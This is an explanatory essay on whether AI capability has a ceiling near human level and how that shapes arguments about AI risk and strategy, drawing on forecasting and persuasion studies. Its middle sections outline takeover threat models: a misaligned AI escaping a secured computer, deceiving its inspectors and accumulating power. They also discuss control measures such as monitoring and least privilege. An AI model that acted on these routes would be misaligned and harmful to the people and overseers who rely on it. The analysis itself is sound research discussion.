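# How assumptions about intelligence ceilings shape AI risk arguments and strategy

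## What an intelligence ceiling is and where it enters arguments about AI risk

An intelligence ceiling is a level of capability that an AI system cannot exceed, either in principle or with the methods and resources available. Its height matters to arguments about AI risk because the most serious warnings concern superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone who expects AI to stop a little above the best human experts will worry about different risks and choose different precautions from someone who expects it to improve far beyond them.

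The question goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", but his argument does not establish where the process would end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that people sometimes tacitly assume it would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He thinks it might end well below those limits.

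Writers also differ on how far a system must surpass people to count as superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reserves the term for systems that reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A system could outperform every living expert individually and still fall far short of this standard.

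### Headroom differs from task to task

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the ceiling for that task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because a careful adult never loses, even to a perfect opponent. Calling the toss of a fair coin has none either, because nothing knowable beforehand bears on the result, so nobody, however intelligent, can be right more than half the time in the long run. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) draws the same distinction between tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly and tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Its example of a hard task is predicting the weather. Beyond about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

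Chess left a great deal of room for programs to improve beyond human level. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* dates the machines' victory at chess to 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue won, and programs have kept getting stronger since. Because chess hasn't been solved, nobody knows how much stronger they could still get.

Most tasks are less tidy than these. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they seem to have. She puts fork design near the bottom, since a fork is already about 95% as good as a fork can be. She expects more room in tasks where thinking time limits speed, and in tasks people do with clumsy methods, such as arithmetic before calculators, which was hard because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Contests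 always leave room for a better player to beat a worse one, but if both sides improve together, neither ends up with more than it had.

How much headroom a task has can also depend on how performance is measured. The research group AI Impacts (2022) notes that even where people already get nearly all the available value, as in making a booking, a machine could do the job much faster or more cheaply. Similarly, a system whose success rate rises from 99% to 99.99% gains less than one percentage point but goes a hundred times as long between failures. Ord uses these two measures to show that the time between failures can grow towards infinity while the success rate only approaches 100%. Anyone who claims that a task has little headroom therefore has to say what they are measuring and whether anything important depends on that measure.

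### What could stop the ascent

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might level off. They range from limits on any possible mind to defects in one particular machine, and they differ greatly in how widely developers share them.

The limits of intelligence itself apply to everyone. Even an optimal reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can lose a game that starts out unbalanced against it, and may find chaotic systems, or systems full of other agents, intractable to predict. Genewein and colleagues describe a formal version of this ceiling. It scores an agent π by

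$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where μ ranges over every environment that a computer program could generate, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so that simpler environments count for more. A theoretical agent named AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it from below. The score is an average over all computable tasks, however, and a system's distance from the maximum says very little about how much room there is in chess, or in talking a parliament round.

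The next limits are on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, a system would have only so much matter and energy to work with. Ord points out that our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow. If a mind that used a whole galaxy would be smarter than one that used a single star, nobody will reach that higher level for a very long time. The best possible exchange rate between resources and intelligence is the same for all developers, but some have more resources than others. A company with ten times its rival's chips may therefore reach a higher level of intelligence before it meets this limit.

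The hardware paradigm and the algorithmic paradigm set two nearer limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm running on the same computing power. Developers share these ceilings as long as they all use the same kind of chip and train the same kind of network. A developer who finds an alternative, such as analog computing, is no longer bound by a ceiling that still limits the others.

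Training data can cap particular skills. The data that developers have, or could collect during an intelligence explosion, lack a great deal of information about many fields, especially knowledge that people never put into words. A system could therefore be superb at mathematics but mediocre at a trade that people learn by hand. Developers partly share this ceiling, because they can all read the public web but each has its own users and private records.

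The last item on Ord's list is earlier stalls, where an intelligence explosion stops because of some limitation in the AI that began it. These limits are the least likely to be the same for all developers, since two companies that start from different systems may stall at different levels. Of the six items, only the limits of intelligence itself are sure to be common to everyone, so Ord treats it as an open question whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level.

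### The physics that most parties grant

Most people in this debate grant that the physical limits on computation lie far above the brain. The limits Genewein and colleagues list include the speed of light, Landauer's principle (a minimum energy for erasing information), Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a given space with a given energy. Ordinary hardware already beats the brain by some measures. AI Impacts cites a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times, roughly ten million times faster. That comparison leaves out how much useful thinking happens per tick, so it is better evidence that AI could think faster than that it could think more deeply. Most people also grant that even an ideal reasoner would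 be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Its measurements would have finite precision, and its experiments on living organisms would have to wait for the organisms to respond. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to work out from such general limits whether a superintelligence could do some concrete thing, such as cure ageing.

### Five links in the argument for AI risk

The best-known worry about advanced AI is that it might be "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity", in the words of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Alignment means making an AI system's aims agree with those its developers or users intend. A ceiling bears mostly on the other half of the phrase, the ability to overpower, and it enters there at five links:

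1. There is room above human level.
2. AI systems cross that room quickly.
3. Capability turns into power.
4. People cannot contain or check the system.
5. One system gets far ahead of the rest.

A low ceiling can break any one of these on its own, because each depends on headroom in a different set of tasks.

If cognitive tasks in general leave little room to outperform the best people, AI catches up with them and stops, and how fast it got there makes no difference. Grace sketches such a world, in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising, formidable virtual prosecutors face formidable virtual defence lawyers, and science has a brief golden age before the easy discoveries run out again.

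Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed depends above all on how much headroom there is in AI research. If most tasks have enormous headroom but AI research has little, because good ideas get scarce or because experiments take time that greater intelligence can't shorten, superintelligence would still be possible but would arrive slowly. There is some evidence that ideas do get scarcer. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by economists that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They doubt that this will hold AI back for long, because once AI systems can do the research, growth in computing power and efficiency could supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year, at the same cost. Their reply addresses the thinking part of research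 but not the time that experiments take.

Turning capability into power takes forecasting, strategy and persuasion. A system might prove theorems that no mathematician can follow and still be no better than a good diplomat at predicting what a foreign government will do. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, though it is unclear by how much. Con artists succeed without predicting their victims' every response, so a low ceiling on predicting people does not by itself imply a low ceiling on persuading them.

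Arguments about control depend on how far AI could surpass people at breaking out of a secured computer and deceiving whoever inspects its work. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can check every move of a perfect player, but a chess spectator often cannot say why a program's move is good and only sees later that the program won. If escape and deception are more like noughts and crosses, people can oversee systems that are far better than them at physics or finance. Grace adds that the people doing the checking will have AI tools too, so comparing AI with unaided people overstates the gap.

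Ord warns that AI which improves AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. A ceiling that all developers share would work against this, because the leader would stop there and the rival would catch up some months later. Such a ceiling could be well above human level and still prevent a winner-takes-all outcome, provided the leader reaches it before its advantage becomes decisive. If developers face different ceilings, everyone but the leader could get stuck at a lower level.

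The risk argument does not depend equally on all five links. Grace's outline of it has a fast route, in which superhuman AI destroys humanity rapidly, and a slow one, in which AI systems gradually accumulate resources until they control the future. The slow route does not require a quick takeoff, and it could involve many systems at once. So someone convinced that AI research has little headroom, or that all developers will meet the same ceiling, has reason to prepare for a different danger but little reason to be less concerned. Both routes require room for intelligence above human level, a way to turn capability into power, and a human failure to keep control.

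### The low-ceiling and high-ceiling views

The low-ceiling view is that there is little room to improve on human performance in the tasks that decide power and safety. People who hold this view expect AI to be very useful without leaving people hopelessly outmatched. They include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology".

The high-ceiling view is that those same tasks leave enough room for improvement above human performance for AI to outclass people decisively. People who hold this view expect AI to surpass humans at strategy and persuasion as it has at chess.

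Both views are about the tasks that matter, and a person can hold either one while accepting every physical limit that Genewein and colleagues list. Grace, whose essay collects holes in the argument for AI risk, guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, but says that this isn't obvious.

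## The view that human performance is already near the limit where it matters

The fullest case for the low-ceiling view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform economies as those did, over decades. They reject the idea of AI as something like a new species that could become so much more intelligent than people that nobody could control it.

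The ceiling Narayanan and Kapoor propose applies to particular tasks, including some through which an AI system might gain power over people. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and the world they describe contains AI far more advanced than today's. They say they don't know what comes after that world, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to foresee the computer.

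### Power, tools and chess

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. They say intelligence has no well-defined scale on which to rank different species, let alone machines. Power is easier to trace through history, and bigger brains had little to do with its recent growth. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

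"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI far outperforms people at chess, where a strong player working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. The paper attributes this to speed, because chess rewards long chains of fast calculation and most work doesn't. Where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole system. The paper argues that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people.

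The objection that intelligence has no single scale is the weaker half of this argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, borrows a joke from a 2017 paper on "super-sized machines" to point out that size has no single scale either. A long, thin snake may be bigger than a person by length but smaller by weight, yet a jumbo jet is bigger by both measures. If AI surpassed people by a similar margin, the lack of an agreed scale would not matter much.

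The joke doesn't undermine the claim about particular tasks, because that claim depends on how well people already do each task compared with how well anyone could do it, not on a general scale.

### Irreducible error

Nobody can predict a partly random event perfectly. Irreducible error is the part of a forecaster's error that no predictor can remove, and it can leave almost no room for improvement.

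Suppose that in each of a long series of elections the favourite has a 70% chance of winning, given everything that anyone could know beforehand. Score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and averages

$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2+0.3\times(0-0.7)^2=0.21$$

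A human forecaster who is slightly too cautious says 60% every time and averages 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% averages 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

Skill affects only the second term. The human forecaster's second term is 0.01, so a superintelligence could improve on 0.22 by at most 0.01.

On this view, the ceiling is low because the task is too hard for anyone, as in Heninger and Johnson's example of the weather. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to human affairs, where they think the irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

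The floor of 0.21 holds only if 70% is the right probability "given everything that anyone could know beforehand". Suppose instead that 70% was only the best estimate anyone had managed so far, and that a patient reader of local news could have sorted the favourites into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. That reader would average about 0.15, below the apparent floor. Until someone collects such information, its absence looks the same as randomness that nobody can remove, which is why a ceiling on forecasting is so hard to locate by argument alone.

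### Two predictions

To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor name two tasks on which they could turn out to be wrong.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

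The qualifiers matter because an AI system that beats individual forecasters hasn't yet beaten a team, and one that changes what people think about housing policy hasn't made anyone act against their own interest. The wording also leaves some slack. It is unclear, for instance, how far to allow for well-known minor human failings such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

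### AI against expert forecasters

The test closest to the first prediction comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Each season, a team of its top forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI forecasting systems, called bots, answer the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for every season so far. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

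| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026, ten Pros and the ten best bots effectively tied. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

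The first prediction holds as worded, since the best bots have matched a team of trained people but not meaningfully outperformed it. The Pros probably had help from AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, Pros use language models, and in one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on the older GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which always compared AI with people who have tools. It also means that human forecasters improve as AI does, so the score could stay near zero for a long time even if neither side had reached a limit.

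A second comparison gives a similar result on weaker evidence. ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute warned that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the results fit parity better than a win for AI.

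Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the parity claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which do better. Few of the questions resembled the geopolitical problems that decision-makers bring to the company; one was whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Another concern is that systems may copy the current market price, which ForecastBench shows them. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested all 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the price, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecaster median didn't either. Prices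 may already be close to the floor of irreducible error, or the benchmark may just have too few questions to detect a small edge.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. One man in Texas built the winning system in fewer than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

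The win is striking, but it doesn't test the prediction as worded. Entrants competed individually, and they weren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The questions ranged from the price of oil to a hantavirus outbreak, over a horizon of about four months. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours an entrant that can check the news constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The writer also thinks forecasting systems aren't near their ceiling, because some of their faults, such as failing to open web pages that people can read, should be fairly easy to fix.

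So the first prediction has held, though the trend seems less favorable to it than the latest score. Bots went from 20 points behind human teams to level with them in about a year, which is consistent with both views of the ceiling. If human teams are close to the limit, the bots should now level off near them; otherwise, the bots should overtake them. The small gain between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show which view is right.

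The kinds of question in these forecasting contests may matter more than the results of another season. Anyone who wants to use forecasting to gain power needs to predict the effects of different actions, often years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary questions. But it reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how will that affect the chance of a crash?" AI's skill at forecasting decades ahead is still unknown, because not enough time has passed to test it.

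### AI against expert persuaders

AI has beaten humans more clearly at persuasion, though on a different task from the one in the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

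The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. One group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than AI did. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI.

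To find out why the AI had beaten the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had been taking a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well for both people and machines, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

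This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Given the same number of words and the same amount of time, AI was no better than the best people, which is what you'd expect if human skill at choosing what to say is near its limit. But they had also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and had named persuasion as one where people are already near the limit. In text conversation, at least, AI was more persuasive entirely because it was faster and could say more.

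None of these three experiments tests the prediction itself, because participants give up nothing when they change a rating on a scale. The fourth comes closer because it measured donations. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

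This is an action that costs money, but it isn't clearly against the person's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor raised that objection before the experiment, in a 2025 discussion of an earlier test in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such a test doesn't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. That objection is even stronger for a test with a £1 bonus, so their second prediction remains untested. A fair test would need people to do something they would clearly regret, which an ethics committee might be reluctant to approve.

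Two more details limit how far the result generalizes. First, AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Second, the experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, so no debater could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs. Such a file is about as simple as an automated tool gets, and the prediction is made most confidently for people who have simple automated tools. Allowing it might close part of the gap, since the gap came from throughput.

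### Why the limit should be at the human level

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason to place the limit at current human performance. In most fields, the best person in a village loses to the best person in a city, who loses to the best in the world, and later champions with better methods beat them all. The AI Futures Project compares concluding that the current champion has reached the final limit to seeing that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

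According to the reply, forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement. But someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. Superforecasters then beat the pundits, and teams, better ways of weighting their forecasts, and modelling software followed. Evolution gives no reason to expect a limit at the human level either, since humans were not selected for the greatest possible forecasting accuracy.

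Narayanan and Kapoor could answer from their own essay that people improved by using tools at every step in the history of forecasting. The limit they describe applies to people with tools, including AI, so it rises with the technology, and this history is an example of their thesis. Their answer works as long as the people in the team still contribute something, which they say is no longer true in chess. If forecasting goes the same way, "people working with AI" will come to mean people who pass on what the AI says, and comparing AI with them will no longer support their conclusion.

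The AI Futures Project's argument gives good grounds for doubting that the ceiling is exactly at the level of the best human teams, but much weaker grounds for thinking it is far above them. Sprinting records can keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts, so the fact that they keep falling doesn't show that the limit is far away. The persuasion experiments are better evidence of headroom than the sprinting analogy because they measured some headroom, even if it came from typing speed.

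### The strategy that follows

If AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, then keeping control of them is a familiar engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that organisations audit systems before and during use, and monitor them so that a person can step in when they behave unexpectedly. They also recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, which cybersecurity calls the principle of least privilege, and using fail-safes and circuit breakers from safety engineering to halt operations past a set threshold. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures might work indefinitely if AI stays as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, so the two sides disagree far more about whether AI will stay that limited than about whether the measures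 would work if it did.

The persuasion results raise some doubt about this plan, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". But limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its advantage in the experiment, which suggests a remedy of the ordinary kind they favour. An organisation could impose that limit on systems that report to its own staff, but not on other people's systems that write to the public.

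"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attacks arrive. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the paper relies more on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff than on the model's refusal. It also argues that defenders should have capable AI to find the holes in their own software before attackers do.

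All this is part of what they call resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from unforeseen shocks while institutions adapt over the decades they expect AI to take to spread. Much of the programme, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They prefer resilience to drastic restrictions on who may build powerful AI. They also favour competition and openly released models, to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledge that competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about the ceiling, and they advise pursuing both cautiously and being more ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

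## The view that the ceiling is far above human level

People who hold the high-ceiling view argue that human ability would be an odd place for the ceiling, though they rarely try to say where it is. They give several independent reasons, some much better than others.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at design could build a still better one. He recommended building such a machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention anyone need make only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out when they quote him.

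Good's argument doesn't settle how much better each new machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers took up that question 45 years later. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get there from AI slightly above human level, he relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system is δ times as intelligent as its designer, then after n generations

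$$I_n=\delta^n I_0$$

If each generation improves on the last by 10% (δ = 1.1), the series passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th generation. But Chalmers also considers a series in which the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never take the series more than about 21% above its starting level, so each machine could build a better one forever and still stay under a low ceiling.

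Chalmers says his conclusion holds "absent defeaters", but he classes a limit on intelligence as a structural obstacle, not a defeater. A defeater, such as a war, a lack of motivation or a ban, stops a system from using an ability it has, while a limit on intelligence means the system never had the ability. A low enough limit would make his argument wrong. He thinks it unlikely that people are near such a limit, because physics seems to leave plenty of room and it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the top. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's abilities led to the computer, for example, while an average person's would have led to nothing of importance. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence of the rate of return over fifty generations.

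Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider public. The book credits Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's best-known remark on the room above human intelligence is that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they filled that niche because they got there first.

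Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they point out that people fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, though nothing in human ancestry selected for either. They attribute both abilities to the versatility of the human mind.

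A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed depends heavily on how far intelligence can exceed human level.

### Evolution's limits and the machine's

A brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel adds in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that a few thousand genes have to specify it. An artificial neural network has none of these restrictions, and a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

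Evolution has also had very little time since civilisation began. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod observes that people have essentially the same mental abilities as they did 3,000 or even 20,000 years ago, and concludes that humans built civilisations almost as soon as they were capable of it, because slightly duller hominids lived for millions of years and never did. The commenter compares people to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach to catch insects, whose air-breathing successors became immensely better at living on land.

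This makes a strong case that human brains are far from the best that physics allows. The amphibian comparison places people near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation, but it doesn't show how wide that range is.

Removing a restriction also helps only if that restriction was limiting performance. Elephants have much larger brains than people but have not developed technology. *Limits to Learning* points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes all ended up at similar levels of intelligence, despite being on very different branches of the tree of life. The essay draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that data is the fundamental limit on intelligence. If so, a bigger artificial brain might soon run out of things to learn.

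The AI Futures Project offers a partial reply. It argues that people differ by orders of magnitude in how much data they need to learn something, so the amount a mind can learn from given data is not fixed, and there is no obvious reason why it should peak at the human level. This reply works only when the data contains the relevant knowledge, which it doesn't for trades that people learn by hand.

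### The best person so far

The AI Futures Project argues that the current champion in a field does not mark the limit of ability, because a larger population tends to produce a better champion. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. A bell curve has no upper limit, so a larger population would always be expected to produce a better champion.

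Suppose instead that ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and nobody can score above 100. The best of 100 people averages about 99, and the best of a million averages 99.9999. Here too the village champion loses to the city champion, who loses to the world champion, yet all three are within a point or so of the ceiling. As with sprinting records, the size of each new champion's gain is what matters, and nobody has a natural scale for measuring it in most mental abilities. IQ scores follow a bell curve because test designers scale them that way.

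Human brains are all roughly the same size and design and use about the same amount of energy, but some are far better at mathematics than others. The typical brain is therefore clearly below the limit on intelligence, even under the constraints that evolution imposed.

Human expertise is also divided among many people. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who can program and do linear algebra, lists fields about which he knows basically nothing, including chemistry, law, rocket science and political campaigning. An AI system that only equalled the best living person in each field would outclass every individual overall, even if it could not surpass the best human in any one field. Its advantage over a government or a large company would be much smaller, because they employ people from all those fields.

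Better tools and methods raise the best performance. The AI Futures Project says it can't be sure whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. This is good evidence that unaided human skill is not the ceiling for a task. It is weaker evidence on whether AI will outclass people who use AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make.

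### Games

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues for keeping AI below superhuman level, lists Go, chess, poker and drone racing among the contests in which AI is already superhuman (*Close the Gates*, 2024). He thinks that if people can specify a task precisely enough to score it, they can probably train a machine to do it better than people generally can. He sees no reason to think that human capability is a barrier.

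AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is an especially clear case. Given little more than the rules and enough computing power, it played chess against itself and within hours was better than any person. Since it didn't learn from human games, there was no reason for its progress to slow as it reached the level of the best human players. Many other AI systems learn largely from text that people wrote, which is at least some reason to expect their progress to stall near the level of the people they imitate.

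The usual objection is that games are closed and simple. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because nobody could let them crash millions of times to learn. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It attributes the long delay to how much data the AI needed, and argues that future AI may need less.

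The answer is fair, but it covers only how quickly a machine can learn to drive and leaves open how much better than a careful person it could drive. "Simple" also covers several different things. Poker has hidden cards and bluffing, and a racing drone has to fly through real air, so AI has already coped with some of what makes the world harder than chess. But games all have a clear score and can be replayed any number of times. Mathematical proofs and software can come close to that, but a negotiation between two governments doesn't. Success at games is therefore better evidence of headroom in mathematics and programming than in statecraft.

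### Are people already universal reasoners?

DragonGod accepts that AI could be much faster than people but denies that it could be a different kind of thinker. On this view, people, unlike chimpanzees, are already universal learners. Given enough time and an aid such as a pen or laptop, a capable person could grasp even ideas too large for human working memory. DragonGod thinks there is no higher kind of learner than a universal one.

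Commenters raised several objections to the claim that humans are universal. One asked whether it was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and at what score it became true. If no such score exists, universality is a matter of degree, and a machine could have more of it than the cleverest person. Another pointed out that any computer can do any task given unlimited time and memory, which real computers and people lack. DragonGod replied that universality in the relevant sense is a property of the learning software, so an ant could have the hardware for universal computation without being a universal learner.

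The more practical reply is that it hardly matters whether AI could have thoughts that no person could ever understand. A commenter gives the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could presumably have learned how gunpowder works, given a few years and a good teacher, but being able to learn it would not have protected his castle.

DragonGod partly accepted this, agreeing that an AI able to think along many lines at once might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries, but doubted that it could solve problems people would never solve. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. The AI outperformed people under ordinary conditions, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers limited it to human speed and length. If superhuman speed is enough to outclass people at the tasks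 that determine who holds power, the high-ceiling view could be right without a new kind of mind. Speed alone helps less when the slow part of a task is waiting for something to happen in the world.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

A writer in The New Atlantis argues that it isn't meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent. Dogs respond to human voices, faces and posture in ways that chimpanzees can't, and crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies the same idea to machines, arguing that even the most capable AI may fail at some obvious tasks and that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability. After Chalmers presented his argument as a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a similar objection, writing for IEET that Chalmers had refused to define his levels of AI.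 The published paper defines them, but its comparison with a mouse assumes a common scale of intelligence, which these critics reject.

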